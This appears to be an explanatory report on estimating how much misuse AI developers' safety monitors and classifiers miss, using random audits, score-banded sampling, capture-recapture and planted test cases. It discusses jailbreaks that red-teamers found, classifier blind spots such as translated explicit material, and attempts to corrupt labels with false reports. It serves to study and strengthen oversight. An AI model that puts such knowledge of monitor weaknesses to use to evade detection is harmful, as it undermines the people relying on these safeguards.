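Statisticians can correct for uneven labelling if every case had some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this condition rarely holds when people's decisions determine which cases get labels, because people never choose some types of case. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still requires this condition for exact estimates, and also requires that chance determines which cases get labels among those with the same recorded features. A service can meet both conditions by sending a random sample of unflagged conversations to reviewers.

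Suppose reviewers check n unflagged conversations and find no misuse. If the true share of misuse is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound. It comes from solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. If 10,000 checks find nothing, the upper bound is about 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million.

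That guarantee is weak when misuse is rare. In the earlier example, a million conversations included ten cases of misuse and the monitor caught nine. A clean audit of 10,000 conversations couldn't rule out 300 misses, so the service could only say that recall was at least 3%. To bring the bound on misses down to 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 conversations and find no misuse. At three minutes each, that would take 15,000 hours, or about a year's work for eight people. Even then, the service could only be confident that recall was above 47%.

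Reviewers' mistakes make the result less certain. If they recognise only 80% of the misuse they read, the bound from 10,000 clean checks rises from 300 to 375 per million. If they wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000 as misuse, they will report about ten cases in 10,000 checks even if there are none. A second reviewer should therefore check every case the first one finds.

### Sampling by score

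A service can get more out of the same number of checks by using the monitor's scores. It divides conversations into bands by score, reviews a random sample from each band, and checks the higher bands more heavily. The estimated number of harmful conversations is

M = Σ N_b × (h_b / n_b)

where N_b is the number of conversations in band b, n_b is the number that reviewers checked and h_b is the number they found harmful. The symbol Σ means adding the results for all the bands. In this invented example, the monitor flags conversations that score above 0.8:

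| Score | Conversations | Checked | Harmful | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 90,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 90 |
| Below 0.2 | 900,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The detectors caught 120 of an estimated 300 cases, a recall of 40%, and missed an estimated 180. The reviewers found 12 of the missed cases by checking 5,000 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 5,000 from all unflagged conversations would have contained about one.

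The weighting is the same as in the correction for police patrols. Each harmful conversation found in the 0.2 to 0.5 band represents 45 conversations, so it adds 45 to the estimate. The estimate is weakest in the lowest band, where finding no misuse in 2,000 checks still leaves an upper bound of about 1,350 misses among 900,000 conversations. Sampling by score is efficient for finding misuse that the monitor scores as somewhat suspicious, but a service still needs a large random sample to find misuse that the monitor scores as completely harmless.

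Anthropic has used *Clio*, the grouping method described earlier, to check a random sample of conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the company's classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

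The disagreements were more useful. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of conversations in one group, about writing extremely sexual and violent novels, but only 31% in another, about unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. They also flagged some harmless conversations about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

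These percentages aren't exact recall figures, because a group can include conversations that don't break the rules. The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so they wouldn't have found violations that both the model and the classifiers missed. They note that a missed conversation didn't necessarily lead to harm, since Claude may have refused the request. For its safety work, Anthropic drops Clio's minimum group size, but the researchers still don't consider the method useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

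### Comparing two sources

If two sources find misuse independently, a service can use the overlap between them to estimate how much both have missed. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a monitor finds 40 cases of fraud and victims report 30, with 12 cases in common. The monitor caught 12 of the 30 reported cases, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all cases, its 40 cases imply a total of 100:

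total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two sources found 58 different cases between them, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The overlap could easily have been 10 or 14 by chance, which would change the estimated total from 100 to 120 or 86.

A bigger problem is that the sources may not be independent. If both find obvious scams more easily than subtle ones, the cases they find will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. For instance, if there were another 100 cases that neither source could find, the counts would stay the same, but the true total would be 200.

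The estimate can also be too high. If the service bans most of the accounts its monitor catches before they reach a victim, few of those cases will lead to a report. The overlap might then be only four, which would raise the estimate to 300. The estimate also rises if the service fails to recognise that an alert and a complaint concern the same fraudster. The method is therefore better for warning that many cases are missing than for counting them precisely.

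### Planted cases, outside testers and victims

A service can measure recall directly on cases it has planted. If it sends 200 known examples of misuse through test accounts and the monitor flags 180, recall on examples like these is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. This estimate is much more precise than one from 300,000 random checks, but it applies only to the kinds of misuse someone thought to plant. Planted cases can also test reviewers, who should not know which cases are planted.

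Pramod and colleagues argue that benchmarks probably overstate safety, because no list of harmful aims can be complete and real attackers can invent new ones. A test can also understate safety if it contains mostly difficult cases, as OpenAI's monitor tests do. The recall figure therefore depends on how the developer chose the examples.

Outside testers may try things that the developer didn't think of. OpenAI had red-teamers attempt six tasks that stood in for creating new biological threats, and its safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. When four private organisations tested the GPT-6 Astra safeguards, none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches that produced help with writing software exploits. Its internal testers could often see the model's reasoning and the full safeguard policies, which may explain the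 difference. An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no jailbreaks exist unless the testers had enough time and access.

Once someone finds a weakness, the service needs to know how serious it is. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easily others could discover them. It also started a programme for security researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. These reports can reveal a gap, but not how many people have already used it. To find out, the service has to search its past conversations for the same technique.

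Victims can report misuse that no tester imagined, and their reports concern harm that has already happened. These reports work best for fraud and stolen keys, where someone eventually notices a loss. A planned attack may have no victim to report it until it happens, and many fraud victims don't know that the fraudster used AI. The number of reports also depends on how easy it is to complain, so it can mislead a service about who is harmed most. If companies report half of the frauds they suffer and individuals report only 5%, the service will get twice as many reports from companies even if individuals suffer five times as many frauds.

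### Wrong and corrupted labels

Reviewers disagree about difficult cases, so some of their decisions are wrong, and those mistakes get into the training data. Some people may also try to corrupt a service's feedback, for example by filing false reports against a rival, inventing explanations in appeals, or using many accounts to make a pattern of misuse look normal.

One safeguard that helps with both honest and deliberate errors is to limit how much any one source influences the monitor. Suppose five linked accounts send 500 of the 1,000 reports in a week. If the service counts at most ten reports per account, those five contribute at most 50 reports, or about 9% of those counted if the other 500 each came from a different person. The cap won't help much if the service doesn't realise that hundreds of accounts belong to the same group, so linking accounts matters here too.

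The service should have a person confirm reports and appeals, keep a test set that users can't influence, and check each new version of the monitor against that set. If it records where every label came from, it can remove the labels from a source that turns out to be dishonest and retrain the monitor, using an older version in the meantime. Random audits are another defence, because outsiders can't choose which conversations reviewers check.

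### What developers publish about missed misuse

OpenAI publishes its monitors' recall on constructed tests, including 80.6% for cybersecurity with GPT-5.6. These figures are more informative than the number of accounts it has banned because they account for misses. But they don't estimate recall in real traffic, and OpenAI doesn't report how many randomly chosen, unflagged conversations its staff have checked.

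OpenAI's simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol are closer to a random audit. Using a uniform sample of past ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with Sol would break its harassment policy. It predicted sexual violations in 0.07% of turns, up from 0.05% with GPT-5.5. These figures estimate how often the model's output would violate policy but don't measure how many violations the external monitor would miss. OpenAI also warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare violations. If four harmless turns in every 100,000 were labelled as harassment, almost half of the estimated 8.6 would be errors.

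The sample also excluded conversations with images and conversations from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who want to hide misuse may be more likely to choose that setting, so the results may not apply to the people OpenAI most needs to catch.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that retraining Fable 5's biology classifier had cut the number of switches to a weaker model by about 85%. It checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no recall figure from before or after the change. Raising the threshold alone could also have produced an 85% drop, while causing more misses. Anthropic rewrote the rules and training data with advice from experts, which makes a real improvement more likely, but outsiders can't tell how much misuse the new version misses.

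Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content. Its 99% figure for the retrained Fable 5 classifier covers only the technique Amazon's researchers found. The *Clio* results are more revealing because they come from real conversations, but the paper gives figures only for groups involving explicit fiction and roleplay rather than weapons or hacking.

Developers have a good reason to keep some details private. OpenAI's public safeguards summary omits information that could help attackers, and a list of the subjects a monitor handles badly would help them. But attackers would learn very little from how many unflagged conversations reviewers checked, how they chose them and how many contained serious misuse. Outsiders could use those three facts to calculate an upper bound on how much serious misuse the monitor missed.
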